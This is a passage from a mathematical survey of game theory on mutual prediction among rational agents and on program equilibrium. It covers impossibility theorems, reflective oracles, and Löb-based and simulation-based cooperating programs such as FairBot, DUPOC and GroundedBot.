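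Ann could add that strategy to her list, but her best plan would then become more complicated, and Ben's list might not contain the new plan. Nachbar proved that this problem persists however long the lists get, as long as they are what he calls *neutral*. Roughly, this means that both players draw up their lists by the same standard, and that a list containing a strategy also contains trivial variants of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. The set of all strategies that a finite program can carry out is neutral in this sense. The proof goes roughly like this:

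1. Take any deterministic strategy on Ann's list. Ben can beat it in every round by working out Ann's next move and showing the opposite side.
2. Ben's winning strategy is a trivial variant of Ann's, so it is on the list of strategies that Ann considers possible.
3. If Ann could learn to predict every strategy on that list, she would eventually foresee these losses and could avoid them by playing differently.
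4. So her original strategy was not a best reply to her belief.

Randomising does not help. If a randomised strategy were a best reply, every deterministic strategy it might produce would be one too, and the proof has already excluded those. Listing every possible strategy would include the best reply, but no belief lets a player learn to predict them all, because for any forecasting method, some strategy does the opposite of each forecast.

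The theorem covers Matching Pennies, Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Battle of the Sexes, however patient the players are. It also covers other games in which no strategy is a best choice against every opponent, if the players care little enough about the future. Nachbar argues that caution alone cannot guarantee successful prediction, so players who both predict well and choose well must have had partly coordinated beliefs before the first round. He does not claim that prediction has to fail, or even that it is likely to.

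### Foster and Young's game with unknown tastes

In 2001, Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, described a game in which prediction almost certainly fails, whatever the players believe at the start. It is a version of Matching Pennies with prizes instead of money:

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | B buys A an ice cream | A buys B a Coke |
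| **A shows tails** | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milkshake |

A and B play once a day, forever. Their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize or minds paying for it. These values are drawn at random before the first day, from a continuous range that both players know. Each player sees every past move, may learn from them by any method, and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

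A good forecast only has to come close to the *probability* that the opponent will show heads, so a player doesn't have to foresee how a coin will land.

Foster and Young start with players who care only about the current day. Suppose A forecasts that B will show tails, and so shows tails for certain. If B is also a good forecaster, she expects this and shows heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. The same happens with any other pair of definite moves. Both players can therefore forecast well only if at least one of them randomises.

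But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both actions are worth exactly the same. If B thinks that A will show heads with probability 0.127, her values must satisfy

0.127 × *u*(buy ice cream) + 0.873 × *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 × *u*(drink Coke) + 0.873 × *u*(buy milkshake).

B's forecast on any given day depends only on her initial outlook and a finite record of moves, so it can take only finitely many values. Her tastes come from a continuous range, so the probability that they exactly satisfy such an equation is zero.

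A slight preference can upset a forecast. Suppose B values the chips at 1.03, the Coke at 0.98, buying the ice cream at −1.01 and buying the milkshake at −0.99. If she thinks A is equally likely to show either side, heads is worth 0.01 to her and tails −0.005. Heads is only slightly better, but she shows it for certain. If A forecasts a 50% chance of heads, he is off by 50 percentage points.

Players who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they might reach some predictable arrangement of rewards and punishments. Foster and Young measure the error of a player's forecasts over *T* days by

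(1/*T*) Σ |*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ|²,

where *p*ₜ is the forecast for day *t*, *q*ₜ is what the opponent actually intends, and the sum covers all *T* days. A player learns to predict if this average shrinks to zero. For a contradiction, suppose that both players do:

1. There are then long stretches of days on which both forecasts are almost exactly right.
2. Neither player can expect to win much during such a stretch. One player's gains are nearly the other's losses, and either could secure about zero by tossing a coin.
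3. If one player were nearly certain to show a particular side, the other would foresee this and win. So both must randomise on every day of the stretch.
4. To do that, a player must be exactly indifferent between, for example, showing heads throughout and showing tails throughout. The probability of having tastes that make this true is again zero.

It follows that, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small, the theorem holds for any two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is not such a game. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, prediction can fail in any finite game, because the payoffs may by chance resemble those of Matching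 Pennies.

This impossibility differs in kind from Anderlini's. Foster and Young's players can reason without limit but see only each other's actions, whereas Anderlini's machines can read each other completely but are limited to what a program can compute. If A could read B's program, he would see her tastes and forecasting method directly and wouldn't need to infer them from her moves. The theorem therefore does not show that two readable programs cannot predict each other.

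The argument also depends on perfect rationality, since a player who falls slightly short of it can be much easier to predict. In the made-up example, if B tossed a coin whenever the two actions were within 0.02 of each other, she would lose 0.0075 points a day and A's forecast would be right.

An outside observer may predict the play better than the players do. Suppose two people play Matching Pennies using *fictitious play*, a simple learning rule in which each player assumes that the opponent will show heads as often as in the past, and chooses a best reply. The share of heads approaches the equilibrium share, so an observer can predict the long-run averages. Nachbar notes that in the standard version of the game, each player comes to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin, although typically neither randomises.

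### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer's condition is easy to meet if the players consider few enough strategies. Wyeth and colleagues give an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or forever, but defect permanently as soon as either player defects. If one player is sure that the other will start defecting in round 10, it does better to start in round 9 or earlier. Whatever a player believes about the other's chosen round, the best reply is another strategy of the same kind, so both players' beliefs can contain a grain of truth.

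This usually fails with a richer set of strategies. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why adding the missing strategies one at a time does not work. If the first player's best reply is not on the second player's list, the second player can add it. But adding it changes the second player's belief and therefore their best reply, which may now be missing from the first player's list. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

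Fallenstein and colleagues laid the groundwork for such a set in 2015 with the *reflective oracle*. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult, and it may answer questions that no program could. A reflective oracle takes questions of the form "Is the probability that program *T* prints 'heads' on input *x* greater than *p*?", where *T* may itself consult the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if the probability is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

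The random answers make it possible to handle a program that tries to contradict the oracle:

```
1  ask whether this program is more than 50% likely to print "heads"
2  if the answer is yes, print "tails"
3  otherwise, print "heads"
```

If the oracle always said yes or always said no, it would be wrong. The only consistent solution is for it to say yes half the time, just as only a 50% forecast could be right about the contrary device. The program is then exactly 50% likely to print "heads", which is the case in which the oracle may answer at random.

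Programs that never finish are another difficulty, because they may leave some probability not assigned to any output. The oracle assigns this leftover probability to the possible outputs so that all its answers stay consistent.

Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set contains every strategy an ordinary program can compute, and the best replies to reasonable beliefs about the set itself. In a repeated game whose rules they know, players with such beliefs eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care very little about the future end up showing each side about half the time.

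Players can also learn when they don't know the game, or even that other players exist, but they have to experiment. A player who always picks the action that looks best may never try one that seems dangerous, and so never find out whether it is safe. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random, giving more likely hypotheses a higher chance, and acts for a while as if it were true. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best reply then approaches 1.

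Some reflective oracles are also *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that get as close as one likes to the right answer. The halting problem is limit-computable too. A program can guess "never stops" while it runs another program, and change its guess if that program stops. Its guess will eventually be right, but no one can be sure at any given moment that a guess of "never stops" is final, so a player who has to move by a deadline cannot rely on it.

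These results are consistent with the earlier theorems because they drop some of those theorems' assumptions. Nachbar assumed that if a set contains a randomising strategy, it also contains a deterministic strategy that the randomising one might happen to produce. This is false for a randomising strategy in the oracle's set. Foster and Young drew the payoffs from a continuous range, but Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a program can compute. The oracle has some freedom in how it handles programs that never finish, so it can then make heads and tails worth exactly the same, which leaves rational players willing to randomise. This is a legitimate way around the theorems, but it requires exact ties, which are unlikely with real preferences and forecasts.

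### Agents that also predict themselves

In most of this work, players predict everything except their own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues study *embedded* agents, which treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can learn that similar agents tend to act alike, without reading their programs. It can then treat its own choice as evidence about theirs, as in evidential decision theory, so two copies can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

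Meulemans and colleagues introduce another oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, to avoid the regress. This oracle answers questions about a single forecast of what happens next. The forecast is a weighted average over every program that might describe the whole world, including programs that consult the oracle. In their main version, simpler programs get more weight. A program that never produces its next output adds nothing to the forecast, so the oracle does not need a made-up result for it. But this approach requires all agents to start with the same weights, and it limits how many times they can consult the oracle before each action, so they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

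These agents can predict each other correctly and still choose badly. An agent might believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be disastrous. It then never departs, so it never sees evidence against this belief, and its predictions about what actually happens may all be correct. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such beliefs can make any combination of deterministic strategies an equilibrium in their weaker sense, which requires only that each agent do what is best according to its own beliefs. For example, two players could defect forever because each wrongly believes that cooperating even once would be disastrous.

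They compare their oracle to a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another. The network always returns a forecast because it does not simulate the other agents, but the forecast may be wrong.

### Why the players need the same oracle

All of these constructions assume that every player consults the same oracle. To see why this matters, change the program that P and Q ran at the beginning, so that it consults an oracle instead of running the other program:

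```
1  ask whether the other player is more than 50% likely to cooperate
2  if the answer is yes, print "cooperate"
3  otherwise, print "defect"
```

Both programs now finish after one query to the oracle, but there are three consistent ways to answer the two queries. The oracle can answer yes to both, so that both programs cooperate; no to both, so that both defect; or each at random with equal odds, so that each program cooperates half the time. Different reflective oracles can give different answers, and nothing in the code of the two programs favours one of them.

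Suppose P's oracle answers yes and Q's answers no. P cooperates and gets 0 points, while Q defects and gets 5. Both oracles are consistent, but each is correct only about players who consult it, and the real Q doesn't consult P's oracle. A shared oracle therefore works much like an advance agreement about which equilibrium to play, and two agents who have never been in contact have no obvious way to get one.

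Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is critical and hard to justify. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

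## Programs that cooperate by comparing code or by proof

Two programs that simulate each other never finish, but a program can instead read the other's code without running it. It can compare that code with its own or search for a proof of what the other program will do.

Both methods belong to *program games*. Take any game in which the players receive *u*₁(*a*, *b*) and *u*₂(*a*, *b*) when they choose actions *a* and *b*. In the program game, they submit programs *p* and *q* instead, and each program reads the other's text and prints an action. If run(*p*, *q*) is the action that *p* prints after reading *q*, the first player's payoff is

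*U*₁(*p*, *q*) = *u*₁(run(*p*, *q*), run(*q*, *p*)),

and *U*₂ works the same way. The pair (*p*, *q*) is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could get more by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies are programs. Neither player sees the other's program before submitting their own.

The definition makes sense only if every program eventually prints an action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) ensures this with a programming language that has no loops, so every program stops. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows any program but multiplies its player's payoff by δ^*t*, where *t* is the number of steps the program takes and δ is slightly less than 1. With δ = 1 − 10^-12, a program that takes a billion steps reduces its player's payoff by about 0.1%, and one that never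 finishes reduces it to zero.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

The oldest program that cooperates in this setting is very short:

```
1  read the other player's program
2  if its text is identical to this program's text, print "cooperate"
3  otherwise, print "defect"
```

Later authors called this program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with a clique of exact copies. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, credits McAfee and Howard with finding it independently in the 1980s. McAfee expressed it as a formula in the mathematical theory of computation, and Howard wrote it in BASIC. Tennenholtz found it again in 2004 and traced the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In Tennenholtz's version, the computer gives each program the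 text of both programs. A program that isn't given its own text can still reproduce it, by a technique called *quining*.

Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Their texts are identical, so both cooperate and each player gets 3 points. If one player submits any other text, the remaining CliqueBot defects. That player then gets 1 point for defecting or 0 for cooperating, instead of 3.

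In the plain game, a player could raise their score from 3 to 5 by defecting, because the other player's move stayed the same. In the program game, switching programs changes what the other program reads, and therefore what it does. Joint defection is still an equilibrium, because if both players submit programs that always defect, neither can get more than 1 point by switching.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

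Game theorists call a result a *folk theorem* if it shows that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. The usual folk theorems concern repeated games, in which players can punish each other later. Tennenholtz proved one for games played only once.

It uses each player's *threat point*, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. In a two-player game, the first player's threat point is

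*v*₁ = min over *y* of max over *a* of *u*₁(*a*, *y*),

where *y* is the second player's move, possibly a random one, and *a* is the first player's best response to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the harshest punishment is to defect, and the best response to that earns 1 point, so both threat points are 1. According to the theorem, the players can reach a pair of payoffs in a program equilibrium exactly when some combination of independent, possibly random moves produces it and neither player gets less than their threat point.

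This includes some lopsided outcomes. Suppose both players submit this program:

```
1  if the two programs' texts differ, print "defect"
2  if this program belongs to the second player, print "cooperate"
3  otherwise, toss a coin
4  if it lands heads, print "cooperate"; if tails, print "defect"
```

The first player gets 3 or 5 points with equal chances, an average of 4, while the second gets 3 or 0, an average of 1.5. This arrangement favors the first player, but the second would get at most 1 point by leaving it. No equilibrium can give a player less than 1, because a program that always defects guarantees that much. With more than two players, the shared program contains a separate punishment for each player who might deviate, which the other players carry out.

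Fortnow describes how later work extended the theorem to moves that depend on a joint lottery. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, the players could each write a random bit into their program. Both programs choose *a* if the two bits are the same and *b* if they differ, and they ignore the bits when they compare texts. Each player then gets their favourite outcome half the time. Neither can gain by choosing their own bit deliberately, because the other bit is still random.

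### One changed space

Suppose the second player's copy of CliqueBot has an extra space in line 2. The space doesn't change how the program runs, but the texts are no longer identical, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 point instead of 3. A comment, a renamed variable or a translation into another programming language would also make them defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

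One remedy is to give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts. This works only for programs that CliqueBot's programmer thought of in advance, and the programmer must check that each would cooperate in return. It would be better to accept any program that *behaves* like CliqueBot, but by Rice's theorem no program can always recognise such behaviour.

The folk theorem makes the problem worse because it implies a great many equilibria, each of which requires the players to submit matching texts. In practice they have to agree on a text beforehand, just as two programs that rely on an oracle have to share the same oracle.

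### Cooperating because of a proof

A more flexible program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate:

```
1  read the other player's program
2  search for a proof that it prints "cooperate" when it reads this program
3  if there is a proof, print "cooperate"
4  otherwise, print "defect"
```

Barasz and colleagues call this program FairBot. It searches for proofs in *Peano arithmetic*, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are texts, and any text can be coded as a number, so arithmetic can express statements about what programs do. This first version of FairBot is idealised, because it searches proofs of every length and might never finish.

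If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome is less obvious when FairBot plays against itself. It seems consistent for both copies to cooperate because each finds a proof that the other cooperates, but also for both to defect because neither finds such a proof.

Most people expect the two FairBots to defect. A proof that the second cooperates seems to require proving that it finds a proof that the first cooperates, which requires proving that the first finds a proof about the second, and so on forever. No finite proof could contain all of these steps, so both searches seem bound to fail. Critch, Dennis and Russell report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, using a version of FairBot that considers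 only proofs up to a certain length. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted defection.

In fact both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. The proof depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □*C* stand for "there is a proof of *C*". Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves

□*C* → *C*,

which means "if there is a proof of *C*, then *C* is true", then it also proves *C*.

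Löb's theorem states that a system can prove □*C* → *C* only if it can prove *C* itself. This is surprising because □*C* → *C* looks like a statement of trust in the system's own proofs, which ought to hold for every *C*. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where *C* is a contradiction. In that case, □*C* → *C* amounts to saying that the system is consistent, so a system that proved its own consistency would also prove a contradiction.

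The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if there is a proof of this sentence, then *C*". Gödel's methods make it possible to construct such a sentence. Assume that the system proves □*C* → *C*. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. One can check that proof step by step, so there is also a proof that Ψ has a proof.
2. Ψ and "Ψ has a proof" together imply *C*. So there is a proof of *C*.
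3. By assumption, if there is a proof of *C*, then *C* is true.
4. So if there is a proof of Ψ, then *C* is true. This is exactly what Ψ amounts to, so the first three steps have proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, *C* is true.

For most statements the argument cannot start, because the system cannot prove □*C* → *C*. Two FairBots supply this assumption through their code. Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* "the second FairBot cooperates". Barasz and colleagues then argue:

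1. By line 3 of the program, □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*.
2. So if both *A* and *B* have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" yields a proof of each.
4. So □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
5. By Löb's theorem, *A* and *B*.

This is itself a proof that both programs cooperate, so both find one when they search. Joint defection was also consistent with the code, but FairBot never looks for a proof of defection, so such a proof could not bring about defection in the same way.

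Two FairBots are a program equilibrium. If one player switches to a program that defects, FairBot cannot find a proof that the new program cooperates, so that player gets at most 1 point instead of 3. An extra space in the code no longer matters, and the two programs can be written in different languages, because the argument uses only what lines 2 to 4 do.

### A limit on the length of proofs

A real program can't search for proofs forever, so Critch and colleagues study programs that consider only proofs of at most *k* characters. With this limit, FairBot becomes DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) had adapted Löb's theorem to this case. Roughly, suppose the proof system can show, for all *k* above some number, that a statement about *k* is true whenever the statement has a proof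 of at most *k* characters. Then the statement is true for every large enough *k*. Two copies of DUPOC therefore cooperate if their limit is large enough, but the theorem does not give the limit they need.

The limit on proof length can change the outcome of even a simple match. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") reverses DUPOC's rule. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD cooperates if its limit is ten characters, because proving that the program defects takes more than ten. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

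Critch and colleagues found several programs whose behaviour is hard to guess from their rules:

| Program | Rule | Result against itself, for large *k* |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | Defect unless there is a proof that the other cooperates | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | Cooperate unless there is a proof that the other defects | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | Cooperate if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, the other cooperates" | Both cooperate |
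| DIMCID | Defect if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, the other defects" | Both defect |

Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC because it cooperates by default and never defects against a cooperator. A proof that both copies defect would make them defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both find it. Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate for the same reason as two copies of DUPOC, although it might seem that each would wait for the other to go first. CIMCIC and DUPOC also cooperate with each other.

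These results do not require the programs to be deterministic. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability *q* if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least *q*. When two copies play each other, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1. If *q* is 0.9, this is at least 80%, or 81% if their random numbers are independent.

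Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (November 2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that for large *k*, DIMCID defects against every program. Critch and colleagues had stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the other defects". In logic, that statement counts as true whenever "I cooperate" is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects quickly yields a proof of the statement. So if there is a proof that DIMCID defects, it does defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists whatever the other program is. Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when DUPOC plays DIMCID. The new result implies that both defect, because DUPOC never cooperates with a defector.

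### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it. The two rules look like mirror images, which suggests that the programs would make opposite moves. This was hard to prove because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them inside the procedure that checks proofs. A statement about cooperation might have a short proof while its mirror image had only a long one.

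Duclaux and colleagues, who call the programs DupocBot and CupodBot, solved this with a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Its axioms assign the number 0 to one action and 1 to the other, without settling which gets which. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. So if we exchange the words throughout two programs, each search succeeds or fails as before, and both programs reverse their moves.
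3. The exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. We are therefore back to the same match with the seats swapped.
4. CupodBot's move is therefore the reverse of DupocBot's.
5. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

With the usual payoffs, DupocBot's player gets 5 points and CupodBot's gets 0. This holds for every *k*, so CupodBot does no better with a longer search.

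Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a proof assistant in which a computer verifies every step. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines. They proved the outcome of each match they studied, except where it depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. In those cases, they proved exactly how the outcome depends on that problem.

### Proving that a search fails

The unsolved matches involve a program that cooperates only because its search for a proof found nothing. To predict its move, the other program must prove that the search fails, and this proof may be longer than any proof the search considered.

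Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot, which looks for a proof of at most *k* characters that it defects against itself. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Finding such a proof would make the proof's conclusion false, which cannot happen if the proof system proves only true statements. So the search fails and AntiBot defects against itself, although no proof of *k* characters or fewer shows that it does. Checking every text of up to *k* characters would prove it, but that proof would be far longer than *k* characters.

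For example, CupodTrollBot defects if it can prove that the other program is CupodBot, and cooperates with every other program. It cooperates with DupocBot because its search for such a proof fails. If DupocBot can prove within *k* characters that this search fails, it cooperates too; otherwise it defects and gets 5 points. Nobody knows which happens. A short enough proof would also settle an open question in logic about how long a proof the system needs to show that it has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length.

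The same problem affects PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to improve on FairBot. FairBot earns only 3 points against a program that always cooperates, when it could earn 5 by defecting. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against a program that always cooperates, but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

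Some readers think that a program that always cooperates deserves cooperation in return. LaVictoire and colleagues reply with the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could "cooperate" by not mutating into something worse, and the person could "cooperate" by going out and spreading it, but nobody feels obliged to do that in return.

PrudentBot's second proof has to show that certain searches fail. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because there is no proof that this program cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that the program cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot therefore looks for its second proof in Peano arithmetic with this assumption added as an axiom. A version with a limit on proof length cannot do this. Duclaux and colleagues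 constructed such a version, but whether it cooperates with itself or with DupocBot depends on the open question about short proofs.

The open cases had only a small effect when Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and unconditional cooperators and defectors. Programs with above-average payoffs became more common over time. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation when the doubtful proofs were assumed to be too long to find, and 95.9% did when they were assumed to be short enough. In every fully cooperative equilibrium among the eight programs, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. These results depend on which programs are included, but three other selections gave similar results.

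### Why proofs avoid the regress

A program that simulates another has to run the other's steps, including any simulation inside it, but a proof can refer to the other program's search without running it. The statement □*A* covers every possible proof of *A*, however long, and takes only a few symbols to write. Critch and colleagues attribute DUPOC's success to this, because Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, so it doesn't need an endless series of sentences that refer to one another.

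A simpler argument does without the self-referring sentence. *Payor's lemma*, named after James Payor, states that if a system proves

□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*,

then it proves *x*. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains it by letting *x* be "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls the group *trustworthy* if □*x* → *x*, meaning that the group will cooperate if there is a proof that it will. The lemma's condition is then that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six steps:

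| | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | If there is a proof that it cooperates, there is a proof that it is trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | If there is a proof that it is trustworthy, it cooperates. (This is the assumption.) |
| 4 | □*x* → *x* | By steps 2 and 3, the group is trustworthy. |
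| 5 | □(□*x* → *x*) | Step 4 is proved, so there is a proof that the group is trustworthy. |
| 6 | *x* | By steps 3 and 5, the group cooperates. |

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, the post that introduced Payor's Lemma, applies it to a group of three programs. The argument takes about six lines, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem, and it makes fewer assumptions about proofs. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that it assumes only that one can infer that a statement has a proof once it has been proved, and that one can combine proofs in the ordinary way.

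The lemma does not apply directly to FairBot because it requires each program to look for a proof that the group is trustworthy, rather than a proof that the others cooperate. Payor explained in the comments that the idea behind this rule is for a program to examine its opponent's reasoning but assume that whenever the opponent checks whether the program cooperates, the answer is yes. This ends the loop of mutual checking after one round.

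Another commenter worried that □*x* → *x* is also true when *x* has no proof. Such programs might then cooperate because they had proved that no argument for cooperation exists, which would be an odd reason to cooperate. The reply was that they can never prove this. Proving that even one statement has no proof would amount to proving the system consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

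### What proof-based cooperation requires

The most obvious drawback is how much computation the proof search takes. Critch and colleagues' programs go through all texts in alphabetical order and check whether each is a valid proof. With 100 possible characters, there are 10^100 texts of just 50 characters, far too many to check. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical, so they worked out what the programs would do without running them.

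Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs check the proof that they cooperate first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But the right proof depends on the details of both programs, so the programmers need some idea of what the other program will look like. The search is likely to take longer the more the two programs may differ. In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that two versions of DUPOC with better search methods could reach cooperation on an ordinary computer, but left open how different the two could be.

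The programs also need compatible proof systems. Barasz and colleagues show that two systems are compatible if both can prove everything in some common system that is strong enough to carry out Löb's argument. Two FairBots can therefore cooperate even if one assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other assumes that it is not. Compatibility is a much weaker requirement than identical code or a shared oracle, since almost any system for ordinary mathematics contains the necessary arithmetic. However, a program that reasons from false axioms loses its guarantee against exploitation, because it might falsely prove that a defector will cooperate.

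Some programs are too hard to analyse. A player might run a billion computationally irreducible steps and cooperate if the final bit is 1. Even if the bit will be 1, proving it may require following all billion steps. If that exceeds DUPOC's limit, DUPOC defects and the player who cooperated gets 0 points. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage because it rewards players for writing programs that are easy to verify, though it also hurts anyone who wants to cooperate but cannot make their reasoning readable.

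Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions might use the same reasoning. Two companies could inspect each other's rules and culture, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. If each has a firm policy of cooperating once it is confident the other will, the statement makes itself true without enforcement. Löb's theorem shows that such circular reasoning can be valid, but it assumes exact rules that each side can verify, and company policies usually leave room for reinterpretation.

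Proofs also don't help when there is no stable outcome to prove. In Matching Pennies, any proof of both moves would give the loser a reason to change. *Modal agents*, such as FairBot and PrudentBot, are idealised programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about their opponents. According to *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma*, whatever mixture of modal agents one player uses in Matching Pennies, the other can find a reply that wins almost every time. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium among modal agents, although the ordinary version has one in which both players toss fair coins.

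## Programs that cooperate by simulating each other

Searching for proofs takes an impractical amount of computation, and it fails on programs that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. Running the other program is simpler, but two programs that always do this never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a small change that lets them finish:

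```
1  with probability e, print "cooperate" and stop
2  run the other player's program, giving it this program to read
3  print whatever it prints
```

This program is ε-grounded FairBot, or GroundedBot for short. The number *e* is small, for example 0.05.

### Two copies playing each other

Suppose that P and Q are both GroundedBots with *e* = 0.05. P has a 5% chance of stopping at line 1 and cooperating. Otherwise it simulates Q, which has the same 5% chance of stopping and otherwise simulates P, and so on. Eventually one of these simulations stops at line 1 and cooperates. The program running it copies that move, and so does every program further out, until the real P cooperates. The real Q runs its own chain of simulations, which may have a different length but also always leads it to cooperate.

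The probability that a chain is still going after *n* runs is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* = 0.05, this is about 60% after 10 runs and 0.6% after 100. It shrinks towards zero, so the chain ends with probability 1. To find its average length *L*, note that there is always one run, followed with probability 1 − *e* by another chain of the same average length:

*L* = 1 + (1 − *e*)*L*

The solution is *L* = 1/*e*. With *e* = 0.05, a chain has 20 runs on average, counting the real player's run and 19 simulations.

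Oesterheld compares the program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real move to the last. The same method can turn any repeated-game strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move into a program, including in other two-player games. The program inherits properties of the strategy, such as how easily others can exploit it.

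### How small *e* must be

Two GroundedBots are in equilibrium only if *e* is small enough. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose one player switches to a program that always defects. The remaining GroundedBot cooperates with probability *e* and otherwise copies the defection, so the defector earns

5*e* + 1(1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*

points on average. This is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation if *e* is below 1/2. With *e* = 0.05, the defector gets 1.2 points.

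A player who defects only some of the time is harder to deter. Suppose the player's program defects against GroundedBot with probability *q*. GroundedBot runs that program separately, with fresh random numbers, so the simulated move and the real one are independent. GroundedBot defects only if it runs the simulation and the simulation defects, which has probability *d* = (1 − *e*)*q*. The player's average payoff is

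(1 − *q*) × 3(1 − *d*) + *q* × [5(1 − *d*) + *d*] = 3 + 2*q* − 3*d* − *qd*.

Substituting (1 − *e*)*q* for *d* gives

3 + *q*[3*e* − 1 − (1 − *e*)*q*].

If *e* is at most 1/3, the bracket is negative for every *q* above zero, so defecting always lowers the program's score. If *e* is larger, a small enough *q* makes the bracket positive. With *e* = 0.4, for example, a program that always defects scores 2.6 points, while one that defects one time in six scores about 3.02.

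Occasional defection works better because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, and a player who rarely defects nearly always faces a cooperator. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, so defecting always gains 1 point. With these payoffs, constant and occasional defection give the same limit, *e* ≤ 2/3.

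The derivation covers every program that eventually stops, because any such program has some probability *q* of defecting against GroundedBot. It assumes that the program cannot detect when it is being simulated. A program that could detect this, perhaps by reading a clock, could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the actual game, earning 5 points every time.

### Why simulation is more robust than comparing code

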